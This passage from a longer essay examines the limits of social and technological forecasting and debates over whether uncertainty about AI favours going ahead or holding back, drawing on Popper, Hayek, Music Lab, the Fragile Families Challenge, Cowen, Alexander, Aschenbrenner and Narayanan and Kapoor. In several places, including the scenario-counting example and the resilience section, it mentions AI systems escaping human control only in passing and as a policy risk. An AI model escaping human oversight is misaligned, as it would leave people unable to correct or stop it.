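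People can often predict a discovery without being able to make it, which is a further problem for Popper's argument. In 2022, forecasters gave odds on an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal without knowing how engineers would build it. Many outcomes also depend little on new knowledge. Popper accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, so his argument rules out predicting the course of history but not making forecasts about a machine that already exists.

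Alasdair MacIntyre applied the argument to inventions in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel. When her friends ask what a wheel is, she has to describe the rim, the hub and the spokes, and in doing so invents it. Acton Institute's *Tempering predictions of progress* quotes his conclusion that nobody can predict an invention that depends on "a radically new concept", because the prediction would have to contain the concept.

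How much this argument rules out depends on how many inventions are radically new. The Acton Institute uses MacIntyre's argument to question a speech in which Bill Gates forecast progress in speech recognition, touch screens and tablets that read handwriting. Gates was largely right, because these ideas already existed and only needed improving. MacIntyre also accepted that putting more scientists on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely.

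His argument is stronger over long periods. Nobody in 1930 could have listed "web designer" among the jobs of the future without first thinking of the web.

### Hayek on patterns and particulars

Inflation was rising in 1974, and economists could not agree on what to do about it. In his Nobel Prize lecture that year, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, the economist Friedrich Hayek criticised his profession for imitating physics (Hayek, 1974).

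Physicists can predict how a gas will behave from statistics about its molecules, without following each one. In an economy the result also depends on how people and firms are connected, so statistics can't replace information about each of them. Hayek called this "organized complexity", a term he took from the mathematician Warren Weaver.

Hayek's example is a ball game between players of about equal skill. If we knew the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment, we could probably predict the result. We can't know all this, so we can't predict who will win, but we can soon tell which game they are playing and what sorts of moves to expect. He called forecasts of this kind pattern predictions.

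Conversable Economist's *Hayek on decentralized information in markets* (2025) gives the example of a source of tin shutting down. Users will try to use less and other producers will try to make more, but nobody knows beforehand which of them will find it easiest to adjust.

Hayek thought the main difficulty in predicting social outcomes was collecting the facts, and that once economists had them, a computer could easily put them into the equations. Scheall, in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, calls this a data problem and argues that Hayek's own view implies a separate theory problem, which lies in the models themselves.

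Hayek gives no rule for telling a pattern from a particular. The cost of solar panels depends on thousands of firms, but it has followed a curve regular enough for people to forecast actual numbers. Pattern predictions are also hard to test, although Hayek insisted that evidence could refute them. In the same lecture, he predicted that policies that fed inflation would make large-scale unemployment inevitable. Unemployment rose sharply in Britain and America in the early 1980s, but many economists blame the high interest rates that central banks used to bring inflation down.

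Some claims about machines are pattern predictions. Economists in 1780 could say with some confidence that if a machine made yarn much cheaper, people would buy more yarn, hand spinners would lose work and some other trades would grow. The question that mattered most to a particular spinner was how long they would be out of work, and Hayek thought nobody could answer questions of that kind.

### Small errors that grow

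In some systems any error in measuring the present grows at a steady rate. Suppose the error starts at *e* and grows tenfold in each period, so that after *t* periods it is *e* × 10^*t*. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *E*, it lasts for

*t* = log₁₀(*E*/*e*)

periods. If the first measurement is wrong by a thousandth of *E*, the forecast lasts three periods. Measuring a thousand times more accurately makes it last six. The extra effort buys only three more periods, and the next three would need another thousandfold improvement.

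Scientists call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found it in 1961, when he restarted a computer simulation of the weather with the number 0.506 in place of 0.506127. The simulated weather soon looked completely different from the earlier run. For similar reasons, meteorologists don't expect ever to forecast a particular day's weather months ahead.

The argument from sensitive dependence is much weaker for society. Nobody has equations for history or has shown that small differences in it grow at a steady rate. Some small differences die out. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so the world would probably have had telephones without Bell. Even in the weather, sensitive dependence ruins forecasts of particular days but not of seasons, so we can still predict that next July in England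 will be warmer than next January.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike comets, people respond to forecasts about themselves. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because a rumour of failure makes its customers withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A forecast can also make itself false, as Hinton's about radiologists may have done.

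Herbert Simon, who made the forecasts about automation, argued in 1954 that a forecaster can allow for the effect of a published forecast on the result. Suppose a candidate will win 45% of the vote if the published forecast is 50%, and her vote rises or falls by a fifth of a point for each point the forecast rises or falls. If the pollster publishes 45%, she will get 44%, but if he publishes 43.75%, she will get 43.75%. Simon proved that there is always a forecast that will come true after it is published, if the result responds smoothly to the forecast.

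However, the pollster has to know how strongly voters respond to a forecast. Nobody knows how strongly people will respond to a forecast about a new technology. A frightening one might lead to a ban or to nothing at all. Simon's proof may not apply if a government suddenly bans something, because that isn't a smooth response.

### The same market eight times

Experts usually fail to predict which songs will be hits, even though hits sell many times more than the average song and so ought to be easy to spot. To tell whether the experts are at fault, we would have to rerun history and see whether the same songs became hits. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this on a small scale with a website called Music Lab, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

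The site offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and download it. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. This gave Salganik and his co-authors eight histories of a market with the same songs and the same kind of people. They used a song's popularity among the visitors who saw no download counts as a measure of its quality.

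In all eight worlds, popular songs took a bigger share of downloads than they did among the independent visitors, and the most popular songs differed from world to world. Both effects got stronger in a second experiment, where the site listed songs by popularity instead of in random order. Watts later wrote in *The New York Times Magazine* that the song "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

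Two groups of people always differ a little by chance. To measure this, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the independent visitors into two random groups. These groups differed less than the worlds did. The extra difference between the worlds came from people following each other, so more research into the songs or the listeners would not have removed it.

Quality still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the others.

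Salganik and his co-authors admit that their market, unlike real ones, had few songs and didn't let visitors talk to each other. They expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising and reviews, and this would make success even less predictable.

In a later Music Lab experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity figures, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs the false popularity became real, an example of Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so there was a limit to how much a false forecast could change the result.

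### A ceiling for predicting popularity

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to measure how much of success anyone could predict. They treated success as a mixture of skill, meaning anything lasting about a product or person, and luck. They scored predictions with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain:

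R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A forecaster's R² score is 0 if they always predict the average and 1 if they are always right. If luck causes 40% of the variation in an outcome, even a forecaster who knows everything about skill can't score above 0.6.

"Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems" analysed 852 million tweets with web links from February 2015 and predicted how often other users would repost each one, using only information available before it appeared. Information about the link alone gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. Adding the past success of the user's tweets raised the R² to 0.42, or 0.48 for tweets with complete information. Past success alone predicted reposts almost as well as all the information combined.

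The unexplained half could be luck or missing information. To separate the two, Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading through a network of 7 million imaginary users, about which they knew everything. They ran each starting situation 1,000 times, for a total of 8 billion runs.

When every post was equally infectious, a perfectly informed forecaster would have scored about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15% from post to post, the score fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each post's exact infectiousness. The more infectious posts occasionally spread very widely, and these rare successes are hard to foresee. Small errors in estimating infectiousness also lowered the score a lot. In one case, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error rose from 20% to 30%.

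Real networks are more complicated than the simulation, so 0.60 is not a measured upper limit for Twitter. But the simulation shows that forecasters can do badly even when they have overlooked nothing.

Prediction gets much easier once something has started to spread. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a study that predicted a post's popularity using only the time the post took to reach its first five adopters. The predictions were more than 70% accurate on all four platforms studied, and up to 83% accurate on Twitter.

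### The Fragile Families Challenge

Researchers have followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. They interviewed parents and teachers, visited homes and tested the children at several ages. In Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 160 teams used these records in a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge.

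The teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and perseverance, and whether the family suffered hardship or eviction, or a parent lost a job or took job training. The organisers gave them the outcomes for half of the families and scored their predictions on families in the other half.

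The best predictions had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula did nearly as well using only the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the same outcome or a closely related one. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the true outcomes, which suggests that most teams had found roughly all the predictive information in the data.

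The small scores need careful interpretation. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² is hard to compare between outcomes that differ in frequency, such as eviction, which happened to 6% of families, and job loss, which happened to 21%. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the contest supports the claim that predictions from the data usually available will be poor, but doesn't show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

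Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, tested whether the six outcomes the organisers picked were unusually hard to predict. They trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes from the same study. The chosen models had a median R² of 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes they did no better than guessing the average. A formula with a single variable typically had an R² only 0.01 lower.

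A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). These tend to change slowly or in a regular way.

### Which ignorance would more data cure?

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) divides prediction error into two parts. Any formula has to predict the same grade for all children who gave the same answers to every question, although their real grades differ. The variation within such a group is the irreducible error. The learning error comes from the difference between the formula's prediction and the group's true average. It arises because researchers have data on too few similar children.

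The name "irreducible error" is slightly misleading, because asking more questions can reduce this error. But more questions also split people into smaller groups, whose averages are harder to learn. Even with only yes-or-no answers, 12,942 questions would allow far more combinations of answers than there are people who have ever lived.

| What researchers collect | Learning error | Irreducible error |
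|---|---|---|
| More families | Falls | Stays the same |
| More questions | May rise | Falls |
| More of both | May rise or fall | Falls |

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the formulas had missed. A girl they call Hennessey got much worse grades than predicted. At nine, she had answered in the survey that she and her mother were "not very close", the lowest option, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out. A better survey question about their relationship would have helped predict her grades.

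Bella's father died unexpectedly after the last survey, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Nothing known when she was nine would have helped predict this. A boy called Charles had low grades for only one term, which happened to be the one the survey asked about. He attended online school from the basement that term and played video games there.

People can nearly always explain an outcome once they know it, so these stories are weaker evidence than the scores. The researchers guarded against this by not telling the main interviewer the predicted or actual grade. They found no short list of unasked questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall.

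The best test of whether much more data would help is a Dutch contest described in *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026). In the contest, 147 researchers predicted which people aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They had a detailed survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and a smaller group of the researchers also had government records on nearly six million people.

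The best model based on survey data identified 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of the people it predicted would have a child did. The best model based on the records identified 64%, but only 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. The records lacked the most useful information, whether people said they wanted a child. Training a model on the records of more than about 100,000 people hardly improved it.

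Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much luck limits such predictions. They simulated people whose age, partnership and intentions were fully known, and left to chance how quickly a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed. On a score that combines the two percentages, where 1 is perfect, the best survey model got 0.76, and the highest possible score in the simulation was between 0.86 and 0.94. Better information could therefore still help, but no model could be perfect. The real limit is probably lower, because the simulation left out other kinds of luck, such as losing a job or a partner.

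New kinds of information may improve predictions more than additional records of the same kind. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. The poor results from surveys therefore don't establish the limit of what can be predicted, though no essay would have recorded the death of Bella's father.

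### What stays predictable

Averages are much easier to predict than single cases. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter study whose model had an R² of only 0.34 for individual posts. When the researchers averaged over posts with similar predictions, predicted and actual sizes matched almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98.

This happens because unrelated errors cancel out. Suppose a forecaster is typically wrong by £10,000 about one worker's yearly income. If her errors are unrelated, she will be wrong by only about £100 about the average income of 10,000 workers. But if something affects all the workers at once, the errors no longer cancel. When each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in the average of *n* workers is

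σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

where σ is the typical error for one worker. With a correlation of only 0.1, the forecaster is wrong by about £3,200 about the average, and adding more workers hardly helps. A recession or a machine that spreads through a whole industry can have this effect.

Physical effects are also more predictable than social ones. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by 5 or 6°C, about twice today's best estimate. He was much further off about how much fuel people would burn. He expected the doubling to take about 3,000 years at the rate people were then burning coal, but the level has already risen by more than 40%.

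Engineers can often predict failures. In the 1850s and 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler loaded axles repeatedly until they broke, and worked out how many loads an axle would survive. He could do this because he had many axles to test. The Music Lab experiment similarly ran eight copies of a market, but nobody can run copies of Britain with and without the power loom to compare the outcomes.

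### From songs and families to machines

The Music Lab is a good guide to how people choose between similar products, such as rival social networks, when they copy each other's choices. It is a poorer guide to machines that are far cheaper than whatever they replace. The best songs in the Music Lab rarely failed, and similarly, a loom that greatly cuts the cost of cloth will probably spread whoever adopts it first. In 1820 it would have been easier to predict that machines would eventually weave most cotton than which firm's loom would win.

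The contests about families and births tested predictions about individuals, whereas disputes about technology mostly concern whole trades or countries. So a low R² for predictions of children's grades doesn't show that nobody can forecast employment. When AT&T replaced its telephone operators, nobody could have said which women would be out of work ten years later, but someone who knew what had happened to other displaced workers might have expected the operators to do worse on average.

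In another way, forecasting the effects of a new machine is harder than the Fragile Families Challenge, where teams could learn from families whose outcomes they already knew. No country has lived with AI for thirty years, so someone forecasting its effects on work over that period has to learn from looms, tractors and telephone exchanges instead. Errors in predictions about different workers may also be related, because AI could affect most occupations at once.

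It was easier for the croppers of Yorkshire to predict that the shearing frame would ruin their trade than to predict what machines would do for British wages by 1900. The frame was already in use in some mills, so they could foresee their ruin without any new concept or a forecast of the whole economy. To predict wages, they would have had to foresee new industries, trade unions and the vote for working men.

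## Does uncertainty favour going ahead?

Governments and firms have to decide what to do about a new technology even if Popper and Hayek were right and nobody can foresee its long-run effects. Some people who distrust forecasts see this uncertainty as a reason to go ahead, and others see it as a reason to hold back.

### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Tyler Cowen made the best-known recent argument for going ahead in March 2023, in the Marginal Revolution post that recommends radical agnosticism. His argument has five steps:

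1. Nobody can predict the long-run or even medium-run effects of a radical technology, as printing and fossil fuels showed.
2. Every specific scenario for AI is therefore unlikely, including human extinction.
3. Destruction is easier to imagine than adaptation, so the longer people argue about the future, the more pessimistic they become.
4. Nobody can choose to keep things as they are. Americans have lived for decades with physical safety and little radical technological change, and Cowen thinks this period is ending whatever they decide about AI.
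5. If upheaval is coming anyway, people should get something in return. AI offers cheap intelligence, help against other threats to humanity, and a longer period of American leadership.

He concludes that "we should take the plunge". He also supports research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

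Cowen is mostly right that nobody foresaw the social effects of printing or coal. It is harder to draw a lesson from how well things turned out. Printing helped spread science and also the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen would still choose it "in a heartbeat". But people can make that judgement only about technologies that humanity survived. Our history might look just the same if a technology that could kill everyone were about to arrive.

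### The alien starship

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accused Cowen of the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, which is to reason that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, and few people would find that reassuring.

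One argument Alexander suggested Cowen might have in mind is that humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions, so the chance that the next one kills everyone is close to zero. Alexander replied that AI could equally belong with the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species succeeded its ancestors. By his count the older species died out every time, so that reference class would put the risk at about 100%.

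Neither comparison is good, because none of the hundred inventions could make plans, nobody designed *Homo erectus*, and scientists don't know exactly why most earlier human species disappeared. Alexander argues that someone who relies on past cases has to explain why those cases are the right ones, and that Cowen didn't.

Cowen might also mean that people should ignore a danger until somebody proves it. Alexander compares this with the start of the coronavirus pandemic. He says doctors told the public to relax because they had found no studies showing that the virus spread between people, but nobody had done those studies yet.

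### A hundred unlikely scenarios

Even if every scenario is unlikely, a disaster can still be quite likely. Suppose someone lists 100 ways that AI could turn out, covering every possibility without overlap, and gives each a 1% chance. Thirty of them end badly, for example because terrorists use AI to design a virus or because AI systems escape human control. The chance of a bad outcome is then 30 × 1% = 30%. To show that disaster is unlikely, Cowen would have to show that few scenarios end badly, or that the bad ones are much less likely than the others.

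The length of the list also depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. Alexander notes that he could lower the chance of death by starship below 0.5% by inventing more harmless stories, in which the aliens want to buy uranium or convert us to their religion. If the person with 100 scenarios merged the thirty bad ones into one called "disaster", she would have 71. Although nothing about AI had changed, giving each an equal chance would put the risk of disaster at 1.4%.

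Alexander makes a similar mistake when he says that anyone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't all have a 50% chance, because at most one of them can be true. Splitting the possibilities into "happens" and "doesn't happen" is as arbitrary as splitting them into a hundred. Ignorance alone doesn't justify any particular number. Alexander's own estimate of a 33% chance of extinction comes from thinking about the question at length.

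Cowen's best reply is that destruction is easier to imagine. Suppose the person making the list thinks of all thirty bad scenarios but only 35 of the seventy good ones. Bad scenarios would then make up 30 of the 65 on her list, or 46%, when the true figure is 30%. She should therefore lower her estimate, but not almost to zero. It is also unclear how strong the bias is. Andreessen finds it easy to imagine AI preventing deaths, and there may be bad outcomes that nobody has thought of.

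### What can be said for Cowen

In Alexander's story, nobody on Earth has to decide whether the starship should come, but people do have to decide whether to go ahead with AI. Cowen's argument is mainly about the alternatives to going ahead. He imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and answers that we will face that kind of uncertainty whatever we do. A world that held AI back would still face wars and pandemics, and perhaps a rival government that developed AI first. Nobody can foresee how that would go either, so the fair comparison is between two uncertain futures.

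Delay also causes some harms that are fairly easy to foresee. If AI speeds up medical research, for example, delaying it means people will die waiting for treatments that could have arrived sooner.

Cowen is also right to be wary of long arguments. He complains about a "nine-part argument" for catastrophe built on unfamiliar concepts. If each of nine steps has a 90% chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones are, the whole argument has about a 39% chance of being right (0.9⁹). At 80% a step, the chance falls to 13%. A reader who finds every step convincing can easily forget this. But a 13% chance of extinction would still be terrible, and if one step is wrong, there may be other routes to the same disaster.

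Cowen's own case also has several steps, including forecasts that the quiet period is ending soon, that governments won't cooperate to slow AI, and that waiting would let China take the lead. He has done well on the first, since AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. But all three are medium-range predictions about technology and politics, which he says nobody is good at. Even if all three are right, the pace could still matter, because people who can't avoid a change may be able to slow it.

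Cowen has more recently challenged people who fear AI to make predictions that investors could use. The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that the investment advice he gets from them is mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia. Like Cowen, they expect AI to become extremely powerful, but they also think there is some chance it will kill everyone. Only the first belief is much use to an investor, because nobody would survive to profit from the second. Share prices are therefore a poor way to settle the disagreement.

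### Aschenbrenner's third way

Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, agrees with Cowen that the benefits of AI will probably outweigh the harm, that the United States has to stay ahead of China, and that no specific scenario deserves much weight. But he rejects the idea that the only choices are stasis and rushing ahead. He recalls that during the coronavirus pandemic, one loud group wanted indefinite lockdowns and another wanted to let the virus spread, while the most useful policy was to develop vaccines as fast as possible and wear masks in the meantime. For AI, he proposes a huge research effort on alignment, and independent auditors who would test each powerful model before its release. Companies would hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe and failed its safety checks.

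He compares AI with nuclear weapons. In the early Cold War, he writes, stray geese nearly triggered the American early-warning system. People didn't have to foresee the geese to want reliable control over the missiles, and they can want reliable control over AI without being able to say how it might go wrong. This is a strong reply to radical agnosticism because it doesn't depend on any specific scenario. It does assume that AI will be powerful enough to be as dangerous as a weapon, but Hayek thought broad forecasts of this kind were possible.

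Aschenbrenner also argues from track records. About a year earlier, Cowen had wrongly dismissed forecasts that very capable AI might come soon. Many of those who correctly forecast that progress, including several founders of AI companies, worry about losing control of AI. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the 2022 forecasting tournament there was almost no link between accuracy on short-range questions and views about extinction.

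Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over twenty years, far below Alexander's estimate. He also opposed the six-month pause that some people called for in 2023. He thought companies would use it to prepare a bigger training run, though he could imagine a pause helping later.

### Joy, Brown and Duguid

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy started from a similar doubt about prediction but reached the opposite conclusion to Cowen's. Joy was a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and did not consider himself a Luddite. He observed that changes to a complex system spread in ways that are difficult to predict. Doctors' overuse of antibiotics, for example, had produced resistant bacteria. He had also struggled throughout his career to make software reliable, and thought engineers tended to overestimate their design abilities.

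Joy then turned to robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. He argued that their products could copy themselves, so an accident could keep spreading, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He thought a small group could cause such a disaster because it would need knowledge rather than rare materials. He also distrusted defences. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system against runaway molecular machines, but Joy feared that it might attack living things.

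He therefore proposed "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which would have been expensive to develop and easy for others to copy. He admitted that compliance would be much harder to check for technologies that companies were developing for profit.

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied to Joy within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused him of tunnel vision because he described the technology in detail but left out the society around it. They thought futurists tended to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy.

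A longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), argues that hopeful futurists do the same. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would soon heat every home and power cars, creating a world without classes or nations. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had only about 100. Many people expected the internet to let workers leave big organisations and set up on their own. Instead, the number of self-employed Americans outside farming fell between 1994 and 1999, the first fall over a five-year period since 1960.

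Brown and Duguid called the shared mistake technological determinism, the belief that you can predict what will happen to society by looking at the technology. They pointed to genetically modified crops, which had looked unstoppable until consumers boycotted them and protesters attacked the companies. They also thought that warnings like Joy's could help prevent the predicted outcomes.

They made the opposite mistake about the technology itself. In 2000 they wrote that robots were unable to learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's command of language. A year later they listed natural language processing among the things that are always just around the corner. Chatbots have since proved them wrong. Joy was also wrong about nanotechnology. He thought self-copying molecular machines were likely within twenty years, but nobody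 had built one by 2020.

Brown and Duguid give a good reason to distrust forecasts that ignore how people will respond, but not a reason for complacency. In their examples, society adapted because people protested, refused to buy things and passed regulations. Andreessen regards the slowing of nuclear power as a disaster, while Brown and Duguid take it as evidence that society can slow a technology down. Someone who trusts society to adapt can't consistently ask people to stop protesting. Adaptation also takes time, so it helps much less if the harm comes suddenly.

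Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were inevitable. Like Cowen, he rejected the option of stopping, but this led him to recommend ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

### Can probabilities of catastrophe guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt forecasts of catastrophe on narrower grounds. They accept that people can forecast elections or AI test scores. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argue that nobody can estimate the chance of extinction from AI by a method that should convince a sceptic.

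Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid without having seen one hit, because they have records of thousands of small impacts and a physical theory that connects size with frequency, but nobody has such a theory for AI.

Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less.

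Past accuracy can't show whom to trust either, because exaggerating very small risks barely changes a forecaster's score. Suppose an event has a one in a thousand chance and a forecaster says 1%. Her mistake adds an average of (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 to her Brier score, while even the pooled forecasts of superforecasters scored about 0.146. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to show that this forecaster was worse.

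Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from democratic principle that governments that restrict people's freedom owe them reasons they can examine, and that a guess expressed as a number is not such a reason. They recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development and think such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

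Aryeh Englander objected, in a comment on the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Englander added that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. The criticism is fair, because Narayanan and Kapoor do more to discredit other people's estimates than to support their own view of restrictions.

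In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus defended the use of probabilities. She argued that they make people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress, and that they work well alongside scenarios. This is true of forecasts whose outcomes can be checked, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept those, and nobody will check a forecast of extinction.

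A better defence of probabilities is that people who refuse to state one still act as if they had one. Suppose a safety rule would cost £1 billion and might prevent a disaster that would cost £1,000 billion. A government that rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as if the rule has less than a one in a thousand chance of preventing the disaster. It can avoid this judgement only by finding policies that are worthwhile whatever the risk.

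Another reader pointed out that a government needs to know how much a given policy would reduce the probability of catastrophe, and that it couldn't learn this from the probability alone, even if the figure were accurate.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think some policies are worthwhile however large the risk from AI is. Their wider view is in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal and to rely mainly on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

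The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI would change jobs slowly but not their view of its dangers. He argued that AI develops abilities its makers don't foresee, which makes it different from earlier technologies and justifies extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that such action is likely to be costly and to fail. Inspectors can track enriched uranium, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, governments would need ever stricter controls on research and publication.

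Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to strengthen the likely targets of attack. For example, hospitals, schools and power grids could use AI to find their own security flaws before attackers do, and companies that make DNA to order could screen orders better. These measures also help against ordinary criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have done little of this so far and that the change won't be smooth.

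Resilience is probably the policy that fits best with doubt about forecasts, because people with very different expectations can support it. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), which Kapoor worked on with people who expect much faster change, reports substantial agreement on near-term policy despite fundamental disagreement about the long run. But resilience assumes that society will still be able to respond after the harm. It is a good answer to a computer virus but a much less convincing one to Joy's runaway machines or an AI that people can't control.

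Their latest statement gives more weight to the possibility of rapid change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL. They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents produced, which suggests that agents can't yet do open-ended research.

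They still expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does. Like Brown and Duguid, they think many of the industry's leaders and its strongest critics share a belief in technological determinism. They now write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", though they oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake.

### What has to be added to doubt

Suppose someone knows nothing about what will happen if a technology arrives quickly or slowly. Any argument she could make for speed from her ignorance would work equally well with "quickly" and "slowly" swapped, so she has no reason to prefer either. Few forecast sceptics are this ignorant, but their doubts about long-range forecasts don't favour either side. The doubts are a reason to keep a wide range of outcomes in mind and to watch what happens, but to decide how fast to go, sceptics need to know or assume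 something more.

Scepticism favours going ahead if waiting is itself dangerous or expensive, as Cowen believes, or if people will be able to repair most of what goes wrong. It favours caution if the harm might be permanent and slowing down would let people learn or prepare. Geoffrey Irving (2026), an AI safety researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50%, gives a common reason for caution in his title, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*. If the evidence will come only after the disaster, people can't rely on correcting mistakes later. But the claim that evidence will come too late is also a forecast, and warning signs may appear earlier.

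People also disagree about who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is poor. Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put it on the innovator, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. More evidence about a technology can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on how people weigh freedom against safety.

Whether people can undo a mistake is partly a question of fact, and the answer varies by technology. Matthew Tomlinson's neighbours could take down their threshing machines in 1812 when they thought the Luddites were coming, but nobody could recall an engineered virus. Even within AI, a company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

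## How fast to adopt a technology whose harms are unknown

Lawyers and philosophers have mostly proposed rules for how fast to adopt a new technology, and these rules leave the probabilities vague. Economists have built models that produce an exact answer, such as a number of years to wait, but only after someone has supplied the probabilities.

### The precautionary and proactionary principles

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the declaration that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. It covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage and asks only for cost-effective measures. Few people would object to acting without full scientific certainty, since governments hardly ever have it. But the declaration does not specify how likely the damage has to be or how much prevention is worth paying for.

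A group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote the Wingspread Statement in Wisconsin in 1998. It calls for precaution whenever an activity threatens harm, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to carry out the activity.

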